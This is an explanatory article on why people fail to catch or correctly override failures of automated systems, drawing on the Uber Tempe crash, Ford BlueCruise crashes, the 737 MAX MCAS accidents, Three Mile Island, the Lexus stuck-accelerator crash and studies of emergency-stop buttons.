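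Some of this decline in checking is reasonable. Suppose a person checks a system every T minutes, each check costs an effort c, failures occur at a rate λ, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs h. A failure starts at a random moment between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average. The total cost per minute is:

c/T + λhT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/(λh)). If the system becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer.

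Suppose the interval between a person's checks grows from 10 s to 100 s as a system becomes more reliable, and the person has 5 s to catch a failure before it causes harm. The chance that a check falls within those 5 s drops from 50% to 5%. The more reliable system still has about 50 times fewer accidents, but about 95% of its failures lead to one, up from 50%.

The formula also assumes that people know how often the system fails, and they can't learn this from their own experience if failures are rare. If a system fails dangerously on one trip in 1,000, someone who makes 73 trips has a 93% chance of never seeing a failure.

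### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Complacency is not only a matter of looking away, so making people watch the road is not enough to prevent it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested this in three test-track experiments, in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. The measures tested included explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise it, and reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

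The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) plots trust ratings for 21 drivers who crashed and 55 who did not, which fits a total of 76 rather than 106. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

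The figure covers both objects, and some drivers may have thought a garbage bag was safe to run over. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers would keep them safe. Both beliefs would make the figure too high for real roads. But these drivers had used the automation for only half an hour, while a car owner may have had months to start trusting it too much.

Takeover-time experiments cannot detect this kind of failure, because drivers receive a request to act and the researchers measure only how long they take to do so. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, drivers had to decide for themselves whether the car would respond. They had seen the object and could easily have braked, but evidently expected the automation to deal with it. Unlike an average takeover time, the collision rate also includes drivers who never responded.

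In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with hands-off automation than when driving manually, and their time-to-collision was shorter. There was little sign that they looked at the hazards later. The only clear difference in gaze involved a pedestrian who never became a hazard, and the researchers suspect this difference arose by chance.

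### Following a robot that had just made mistakes

People may keep following an automated system even after they have seen it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had participants follow a robot in an ordinary guidance task, then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions in the emergency, although half had watched it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans*, that the team had not expected everyone to follow it.

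The group that had seen the robot's mistakes was small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would all follow it about 5% of the time.

The more serious problem is that the participants had volunteered for a study, so they may have guessed that the smoke was harmless or that the researchers wanted them to follow the robot. Following it was also an easy way to choose a route quickly, whereas a driver who relies on a car's automation is choosing not to act. The experiment is therefore better evidence that seeing a failure does not always reduce reliance than it is of how people would behave in a real fire. Wagner (2024) said in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that his group's work shows people tend to overtrust robots, but he was one of the original researchers, so this is not independent confirmation.

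### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its only occupant was an operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

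| Time before impact | Speed | Automated system | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 6 s | 44 mph | has not yet detected the pedestrian | looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | looking down |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | lidar detects an unknown object; system assumes it is stationary | looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | looking down |
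| 2.6 s | 45 mph | classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | looking down |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | looking down |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 s | looking down |
| about 1 s | 43 mph | still suppressing braking | looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | looking at the road |
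| 0.02 s | 39 mph | disengages when the operator steers | starts to steer left |

She braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The system detected the pedestrian early but did not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted her that the suppression had begun. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the impact speed.

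Removing the suppression would have achieved little unless Uber had also allowed the brakes to act faster. The system limited its braking to 7 m/s². If the car had braked at that rate from 1.2 s before impact, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 18 mph. But because of another limit, braking took 1.4 s to build up to 7 m/s², so the impact speed would have been about 35 mph.

The operator began steering about a second after she looked up, which is quick by the standards of takeover experiments but was still too late. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². Even at that rate, she would have had to start braking 1.1 s before impact to stop in time.

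The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to respond. It calculated 1.9 s from the point where the car left a bend, or 3.5 s from the first radar detection. It appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 s stopping time from the time to impact. As in the example of the obstacle 150 metres ahead, this is too strict, because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. The operator would have had nearly a second more in both cases, which strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time.

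Victor and colleagues' result suggests that even some attentive operators might have waited for the car to brake. Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, which left them little time to realize that the system would not respond.

### Complacency or ordinary distraction

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

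The NTSB treats the Uber operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. One crash cannot show that this experience caused her to look away, since people also use phones in cars without automation. But few drivers could look away for 26.5 s at a time while steering by hand, so the automation at least made that degree of distraction possible.

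Uber had also weakened the supervision of its operators. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the car and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. Supervisors could have seen the operator's habits in recordings from the inward-facing camera, but they rarely reviewed such recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

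### Two hands-free Fords

In its final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB found a similar reliance on automation in two crashes that killed three people in 2024. Both drivers were using Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera monitors where they are looking. In both crashes, the Ford hit a stationary vehicle at over 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

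In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car warned him twice to look at the road, 29 s and 8 s before the crash. In the last 5 s, he looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 s in total. The monitoring system still recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

This happened because the system defined distraction as looking away continuously for more than 5 s. A forward glance of 0.2 s reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 s, glance up for 0.2 s and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, watching the road only 4% of the time. At its speed of 75 mph, the car would travel 164 m each time the driver looked away.

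The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about trust because the driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling 27 mph over the speed limit. She was probably also using her phone. The monitoring system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, so she could have used her phone without triggering a warning.

Both drivers were relying on a system with a limitation that was hard to discover. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. The owner's manual describes other limitations, but not this one. A driver who has often seen the car slow for traffic has good reason to trust it to slow for moving vehicles, and might well expect it to slow for stationary ones too.

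Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, did not activate in either crash. Ford said it would not expect such systems to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle in these conditions.

In response, Ford told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is consistent with the NTSB's criticism, which is mainly about what the system allowed drivers to do when it worked as designed. The journalist David Shepardson reported that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had three pending investigations into BlueCruise.

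No one knows how often drivers fail to intervene, partly because carmakers do not hear about every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum. Tesla, whose cars send back more crash data, accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 incidents reported to NHTSA. The NTSB concludes that crashes are probably underreported, so Tesla's share of the reports does not show that its system is more dangerous.

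### What false alarms do

Uber and Ford both limited automatic braking because they feared false alarms. Ford worried that a car might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stationary vehicle and brake suddenly in fast traffic. False alarms can also teach people to ignore warnings, which is the opposite error to overreliance.

When hazards are rare, most warnings can be false even if the system is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that one situation in 10,000 is dangerous and that a system warns in 99% of dangerous situations and 1% of safe ones. In a million situations, it would give 99 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones. Only about one warning in a hundred would be real, even though the system classifies 99% of situations correctly.

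In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested groups for which 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were real. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be real. If only 25% of alarms are real and people cannot tell which, this strategy makes them ignore 75% of the real ones.

Responding to only some alarms is often a poor strategy. If missing a real alarm does much more harm than responding to a false one, it is better to respond every time. That becomes less attractive when each response is disruptive, such as shutting down a plant.

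People who do respond may first check whether the alarm is real. The operator of the petrol tank had time to do this, with 6 minutes to spare when few other alarms were sounding, but a driver with 2 s to brake would not.

A more sensitive warning system detects more hazards, but people may respond to a smaller share of its warnings and so act on fewer hazards overall. For example, if a system detects 80% of hazards and people respond to 90% of its warnings, they act on 72% of hazards. If a more sensitive version detects 95% of hazards but people respond to only 70% of its warnings, they act on about 67%.

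### Remedies that improve attention

Driver monitoring and reminders address the simplest form of complacency, which is not watching the road. The NTSB recommends that Ford close the gaps in BlueCruise by counting short distractions over a longer period, distinguishing a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in front of it, and timing alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. Adding up short glances away from the road would probably have identified the San Antonio driver as distracted. It might not have prevented the crash, since he had already received two warnings in the half minute before it.

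Some cars check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with drivers, one of whom described forgetting to nudge the wheel during a phone call until the car beeped and prompted them to take over. Ending the automation discourages inattention, but it also returns control to a driver who was not paying attention. Another driver found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off the automation.

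Neither approach would have helped the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments who were already watching the object and holding the wheel when they hit it, because they needed to know that the car would not stop.

Crash rates are also discouraging. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that vehicles with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features. The study covered older models from two manufacturers, so it provides little evidence about the latest monitoring systems.

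### Practice failures and displays of uncertainty

Planned practice failures could change people's expectations more directly. In the checking model, a person who has recently seen a failure should expect the next one sooner and check more often.

But people who have practised a response may still not be watching when they need it. Uber's training included a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. The Tempe operator had completed the company's training and still missed a jaywalking pedestrian because she was looking at her phone. Robinette and colleagues' participants had just seen the robot make mistakes and followed it anyway. Practice failures would probably work better if they came unannounced during normal use, like the alarms proposed for plant drills. On a public road, however, causing a failure deliberately would be dangerous.

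An automated system could also show people when it is uncertain. The system in Tempe repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian without alerting the operator. A sound at the first change, 5.2 s before impact, would have given her about 4 s to look up and start braking. But test vehicles probably misclassify harmless objects all the time, so a sound at every change could quickly become another source of false alarms. The system might instead warn only about an unidentified object moving towards the car's path, although it would then need to track the object's movements.

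Displays of uncertainty also help only if the system can detect its own limits. In San Antonio, the automatic braking system had not detected a hazard, so it had no uncertainty to display. The driver monitoring system classified the driver as attentive with fairly high confidence when he was not.

### Relying less on the person

Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either avoid relying on the driver or make sure the driver unmistakably understands the need to act. Automatic emergency braking takes the first approach. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

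Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded in Tempe, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research organisation's track test with a dummy, the car also either avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

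After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking active during automated driving and removed the one-second suppression from its own system. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, and false alarms are easier to avoid at low speeds. It also put a second person back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time.

The Ford crashes show why automatic braking cannot yet replace a watchful driver at highway speed. BlueCruise also let drivers switch off emergency braking while driving hands-free, which the NTSB wants Ford to end in new vehicles. A recent US safety standard sets requirements for how automatic braking performs with stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night, the conditions in which both Fords failed to brake.

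## How understanding affects which override people choose

People who notice a failure and are willing to intervene may still choose an action that doesn't work. Some don't realise that the automation is causing the problem, so they respond to the symptoms. Others misread what the system is doing and stop the wrong part of it. Others choose the right control but don't know how it works.

*Mode confusion* can cause any of these errors. A mode is a state that changes how a system behaves or responds to its controls, and mode confusion is being mistaken about which mode the system is in or what that mode does. For example, someone who doesn't realize caps lock is on may enter their password in the wrong case.

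### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

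The original version of MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It moved the stabiliser when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the high reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they let go. To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor. This also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel.

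This design makes mode confusion more likely, because pilots who have switched off the autopilot have little reason to suspect that software is still moving the stabiliser.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and could counter it with the normal controls. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The NTSB's report does not define "immediate" in seconds.

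On this basis, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined the safety requirements that the supporting systems had to meet.

Boeing had also tested pilots in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this, so the pilots received none of the other alerts it produces. All the symptoms pointed to the stabiliser, so the test is weak evidence of how well pilots would diagnose the real fault.

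### Three crews with the same fault

Three crews faced a false angle-of-attack reading that triggered MCAS. The first two flew the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive flights.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, previous flight | Countered several movements with electric trim, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Kept countering the movements with electric trim | Crashed, 189 dead |
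| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Countered two movements, used the cutout switches, later reconnected the motor | Crashed, 157 dead |

On all three flights, the stick shaker vibrated the captain's control column, which is normally a warning that the aircraft is about to stall. Other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. None of these alerts identified the stabiliser as the problem. The usual response to a stall warning is to lower the nose, but MCAS was already pushing it too low.

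The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how pilots would respond to several alerts at once. It compared the crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes.

The crew of Lion Air 610 also disabled MCAS for almost two minutes, apparently without knowing it, by extending the flaps. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes, or at least once every 18 seconds on average. The crew countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few. Small shortfalls add up, so if pilots undo 90% of each of 20 equal movements, the stabiliser ends up as far out of position as it would after two uncorrected movements.

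The captain on the previous flight had found the cause by trial. He moved the switches to cutout and then back to normal, and the problem returned almost immediately. He then cut the motor out again and left it off. But even his crew had countered several movements before using the switches, so none of the three crews behaved as Boeing had assumed.

### Why the cutout switches did not save Ethiopian 302

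MCAS first pushed the Ethiopian aircraft's nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to correct this about 12 seconds after it started, and he reversed only part of it. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. He fully countered this second movement, but the aircraft was still not back in trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

Disconnecting the stabiliser's trim motor stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a nose-down position. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, and could no longer use the electric trim to correct the stabiliser's position. Ethiopian investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, described the force needed to trim by hand as "unbearable". They thought the crew had reconnected the motor to find another way of relieving that force.

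About 32 seconds before impact, the pilots made two brief electric trim inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft began its final dive.

This crew had found the switches that stopped the automation, but using them safely also depended on the stabiliser's position at that moment, because the switches did not reverse what MCAS had already done. They also disabled the pilots' electric trim, which a switch that disconnected only MCAS would have left available.

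### Training or design

The Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB disagree about how much the crew's actions contributed to the crash. According to AIN (2022), the Ethiopian report described the crew as acting "per the procedure", which the NTSB disputed. The NTSB argued that the report should have examined why the pilots did not use more electric trim to raise the nose, and whether they understood that higher airspeed makes the column and the trim wheel harder to move.

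Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports the NTSB's position that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews. Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions four months before the crash, but Aviation Week notes that regulators had required airlines to pass them on, not to provide formal training. In a later news release, the NTSB (2023) again criticised the investigation for paying too little attention to human performance.

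These criticisms are compatible with the NTSB's findings about Boeing. Showing that a crew could have recovered the aircraft does not establish how many crews would have done so with the same alerts and preparation. According to the NTSB's 2019 summary, the procedure requires pilots to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, move the switches to cutout and trim by hand. A crew could reach the last step with the aircraft badly out of trim and not be strong enough to complete it.

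Changing the design seems a more dependable remedy than better training. Training could have taught pilots to restore the trim before disconnecting the motor and to control their speed, but every crew would still have had to get the order right under pressure. These details were critical because the design let one faulty sensor set off repeated trim movements, and the safety assessment relied on pilots to compensate.

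### Three Mile Island and the wrong override

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators overrode a system that was working correctly. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The valve then stuck open, and water escaped.

The operators at Three Mile Island took a light in the control room as proof that a valve had closed. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it.

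The operators also relied on the water level in the pressuriser. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An Extremely Small Malfunction and Then Something Terrible Happened* (1979) explains that they were trained to watch this level because a high level normally meant there was enough water. But the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so the level there could stay high while the reactor was losing water.

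Together, the two indicators therefore wrongly suggested that the valve was closed and there was plenty of water. When the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut back the flow because they thought the system was overfilling. Their action would have made sense if they had been right about the plant's state.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons (121,000 litres) of coolant, over a third of the cooling system's capacity. Operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, or prevented serious damage by leaving the emergency pumps running. The rule against cancelling a correct safety action is meant to keep those pumps on.

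The Kemeny Commission agreed that keeping the emergency cooling on would have made the accident relatively insignificant, but did not accept "operator error" as its fundamental cause. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not make clear that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve. The regulator had also concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size.

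The misleading light was only partly responsible, since the operators also ignored other signs that the valve was open. But a display of the valve's actual position would have directly contradicted their explanation. The control system at the Milford Haven refinery misled its operators about a valve in much the same way.

### The start button in the Lexus

On 28 August 2009, an off-duty highway patrol officer was driving three relatives near San Diego in a Lexus ES350 that a dealer had lent him. The accelerator stuck, and the car crashed at over 100 mph, killing all four. The sheriff's report concluded that the pedal had caught on a rubber floor mat made for a different Lexus.

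NHTSA already knew about this hazard. Its *ODI Resume* (2007), the summary of an earlier investigation, described how drivers of the same model had tried and failed to stop their cars. NHTSA's *2007 Lexus ES-350 Unintended Acceleration* reports tests of the available overrides.

| Override | What made it difficult |
| --- | --- |
| Brake | Needed over 150 lb of force on the pedal, compared with 30 lb normally |
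| Start button | Had to be held for three seconds while the car was moving |
| Neutral gear | Its marking was closest to the entrance to a "sport" mode |

The brakes were weaker because their power assistance depends on engine vacuum, which can't be replenished at full throttle. A driver who pumps the pedal uses up the remaining vacuum. In the tests, the stopping distance rose from under 200 feet (61 m) to over 1,000 feet (305 m).

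The start button is a clear example of mode confusion. A brief press turned the engine off when the car was stationary, but not when it was moving. NHTSA found that some drivers seemed not to know this and could not turn the engine off. Requiring a longer press in a moving car presumably guards against accidental shutdown, since one Lexus manual warned that stopping the engine while driving could affect the brakes and power steering.

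NHTSA also surveyed 1,986 owners of the 2007 model, and 600 replied. Of these, 59 reported unintended acceleration, about 10% of those who replied and 3% of those contacted. Owners who had experienced the problem were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence that drivers did not know how the button worked than of how often pedals stuck.

### Another driver had already stopped the same car

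Days before the fatal crash, another customer borrowed the same Lexus and accelerated hard to get in front of a truck. The accelerator stuck, and the car reached 80 to 85 mph. According to the sheriff's report in NHTSA's file, he pressed the start button a few times without success. He also braked hard, without pumping, until the car slowed to 25 to 30 mph. He then shifted into neutral, stopped and freed the pedal from the mat.

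This driver did not know that he had to hold the button. He and the officer both owned 2006 Lexus IS250s, and investigators found a manual in the officer's IS250 that described the three-second hold. An owner could therefore have the manual in the car and still not know about the hold in an emergency.

Nobody knows whether the officer tried the button. According to the sheriff's report, he probably did not know that it had to be held for three seconds. A passenger's emergency call lasted 50 seconds, and when the dispatcher asked if they could turn the car off, the passenger did not answer. The officer had time to hold the button for three seconds, although the car would have travelled about 150 m in that time at 113 mph, the lowest speed investigators calculated.

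The brakes probably had some effect at first. Witnesses saw the car travelling slowly on the hard shoulder before it passed them at very high speed, and its brakes later showed signs of prolonged heavy use. According to the report, the earlier driver's emergency stop may already have damaged them.

NHTSA had once relied on an assumption much like Boeing's. In a 2004 memo about possible throttle faults in other Toyota and Lexus models, an investigator stated the agency's position that drivers could control or stop the car by pressing the brake. That might be true of a brief surge, but the 2007 tests show that it is much less realistic when the throttle stays open and the brakes have lost their power assistance.

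### Making the brake pedal the override

After the crash, Toyota told owners to hold the button firmly for at least three seconds and not tap it. Lexus Enthusiast (2009) reported that Toyota also announced design changes, including a reshaped accelerator pedal, new mats and a brake override for several models.

A brake override cuts power to the throttle when the driver presses both pedals (Insurance Journal, 2019). A driver with a stuck accelerator will usually brake anyway, so the system makes the obvious action work. It should also restore braking assistance. In NHTSA's tests, the vacuum that powers this assistance recovered quickly whenever the car's stability control temporarily closed the throttle, even with the accelerator still stuck.

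Brake override requires the driver to press the brake, so it does not help someone who presses the accelerator by mistake. It also cannot repair brakes that have already overheated.

In 2012, NHTSA proposed requiring brake-throttle override in vehicles of up to 10,000 lb with electronic throttle control. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*. According to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Withdraws Brake Throttle Override Mandate*, the agency considered the rule unnecessary because all passenger vehicles from the 2018 model year already had the system. Safety advocates replied that manufacturers might have installed it because they expected the rule, and could later drop it or sell it as an extra. NHTSA also saw "substantial challenges" in designing an objective test, according to Insurance Journal.

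### Whether explanations change actions

An explanation can improve people's reported understanding without improving their behavior. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, for instance, explicit instructions about the automation's limits did not prevent every collision.

The 737 MAX flights offer weaker but more detailed evidence. The two Lion Air crews flew before most pilots had heard of MCAS, yet one of them still chose the right switches. Airlines had received an explanation of the fault before the Ethiopian flight. Its crew discussed the cutout switches after only two automatic trim movements, so the explanation may have helped them recognise the problem. However, they did not restore the trim before using the switches, and they later reconnected the motor although the instructions were to leave it off. There were only three flights, and the differences between them could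 also reflect the pilots' experience or the severity of the fault.

People do not always need to understand the cause of a problem to stop it. The successful Lion Air crew only had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself and know which switches stopped it. In an emergency, a short instruction that links a visible symptom to an action may therefore be more useful than a full explanation of the software.

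Asking people whether they understand an override can greatly overstate the benefit of explaining it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 drivers know they must hold the start button to stop the engine, and that a leaflet raises this to 80. If only half of those who know remember it in an emergency, the number who stop the engine rises from 10 to 40. A questionnaire would show an increase of 60 drivers, twice the real improvement of 30. If the button also responded to several quick presses, it could work for drivers who had never read the leaflet but pressed it repeatedly.

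To find out whether an explanation improves interventions, researchers would have to give it to only one of two groups, then expose both to an unexpected fault. They would need to record which controls people used, in what order, and whether the system recovered. The fault should produce all its usual alerts, unlike the one in Boeing's simulator tests. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and to require manufacturers to use them.

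### Designing an override people can use

The clearest improvement is to provide one obvious action that works without a diagnosis. With brake override, pressing the brake does this for a stuck accelerator. No single action makes every aircraft fault safe, but a cockpit display could show the crew which action to take first. The NTSB recommended such diagnostic tools. The display would have to recognise the fault, which seems feasible in these cases because the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 20° on the Lion Air flights and 59° on the Ethiopian one.

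An override should also have the same effect in every mode. The start button needed a longer press when the car was moving, which is when a driver might need it most urgently. Electric trim on the 737 MAX reversed an MCAS movement but kept MCAS off for only five seconds. A better override would keep the automation off until the person deliberately restored it, as stop circuits do by latching.

People can also trigger an override this simple by accident. Requiring a long press reduces that risk but hides the control's function from anyone who does not know about the delay. Designers could place the control where people are unlikely to touch it by mistake, or let a quick series of presses have the same effect as a long one.

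Finally, people need to see whether the override has worked. The light at Three Mile Island showed that the command to close the valve had been sent, but the operators needed to know the valve's position or whether water was still flowing. A position sensor can fail too, so a separate flow or temperature reading would be a useful check. The Ethiopian crew needed to know not only that the motor was off but also, before disconnecting it, whether they could still move the stabiliser by hand.

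## When people press an emergency stop

A person can press an emergency stop without knowing what has gone wrong, which should make it the easiest override to use. They still need to be able to reach it and operate it under stress, have the authority to stop the machine, and not expect punishment if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Most experiments concern reach and speed, often with industrial robots, while accident reports describe stops that were missing or nobody used.

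### Reaching the button

Workers program many robots from a teach pendant, a handheld control unit that lets them stand near the arm. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested where the pendant's stop button should go. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held a mock pendant and watched a robot repeat a task. They kept three fingers on a touch pad until the robot moved erratically, then let go and pressed the stop button. Each man made 60 stops, three for each combination of ten button positions and two diameters.

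| Surface of the pendant | Half-inch (1.3 cm) button | One-inch (2.5 cm) button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front, with the other keys | 0.13 s | 0.11 s |
| Right side | 0.15 s | 0.14 s |
| Left side | 0.17 s | 0.15 s |
| Top | 0.17 s | 0.16 s |

These averages cover only the movement of the hand, because the timer started when the fingers left the pad. Buttons on the front were fastest, probably because the hand did not have to change direction. The larger button saved about 0.01 s on average. At 25 cm/s, the maximum slow speed in an American robot standard of the time, the robot arm would move only about 1.5 cm further with the worst combination than with the best. The participants had practised 20 stops, stood behind a barrier and had heard that the robot often malfunctioned, so a frightened worker might gain more from a well-placed button.

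When a button has a guard to prevent accidental presses, people take longer to press it and fail to activate it more often than when it has no guard. People do better with a 3-inch mushroom-shaped button than with an unguarded 7/8-inch one.

The distance to a button mounted near the robot matters more than a button's position on a pendant. Ikeda and colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health measured this and published the results in the proceedings of the *8th International Conference Safety of Industrial Automated Systems* (2015), held by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. Five men pressed a stop button when a lamp 1.5 m in front of them lit up. The researchers varied the button's height, distance and angle, scaling height to each man's shoulder height and distance to his arm length.

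In one example, a man took 0.71 s to press a shoulder-height button at full arm's length and 0.44 s when he stood half a metre closer. A robot arm moving at 25 cm/s would travel nearly 7 cm in the time saved. Tilting the button to 45 degrees gave the fastest press in over 80% of trials when nothing else changed, but the advantage was unclear when other conditions varied. These times are optimistic for a workplace because the men were waiting for a signal lamp and had nothing else to do.

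Rules on where to put a stop button leave designers a lot of freedom. Ikeda and colleagues cite a semiconductor industry guideline that allows the button to be up to 3 m from the working position. Walking 3 m at 1.5 m/s takes 2 s, during which an arm moving at 25 cm/s travels half a metre. The problem is worse with a mobile robot that carries its own stop button, because a person has to approach the moving machine to press it. Fujitani, Oonishi and colleagues, in *Proposal of a next-generation emergency stop system that "Assist" human for well-being*, give this as a reason to develop other ways of stopping such robots, although their paper comes from a company that makes switches.

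Response times that include only successful presses can also make a design look better than it is. A hurried person may miss the button or not push it in far enough. In a related Japanese project, *Overall Measurement of Emergency Stop Characteristics for Robot Coexisting with Human Being*, Suzuki, Nakamura and colleagues (2015) describe speed and certainty as inversely related. A useful test would therefore report the share of failed presses next to the average time.

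### How far the arm moves first

A person has to notice that a robot is doing something wrong before reaching for the stop button. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) divides the response into perception, decision and hand movement, and reports a pilot experiment that measured the total time. Nine men watched a robot arm move to a target and back 20 to 30 times per trial. In three of these movements, chosen at random, the arm overshot the target and the men had to hit a stop button.

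When the arm moved at 15 cm/s, people took about 0.40 s to press the stop, and the arm overran by 6 cm. At 25 cm/s, they took 0.31 s and the arm overran by about 7.5 cm. At 45 cm/s, they took about 0.25 s and it overran by 10.9 cm. Faster movements were evidently easier to notice, so tripling the speed did not quite double the overrun.

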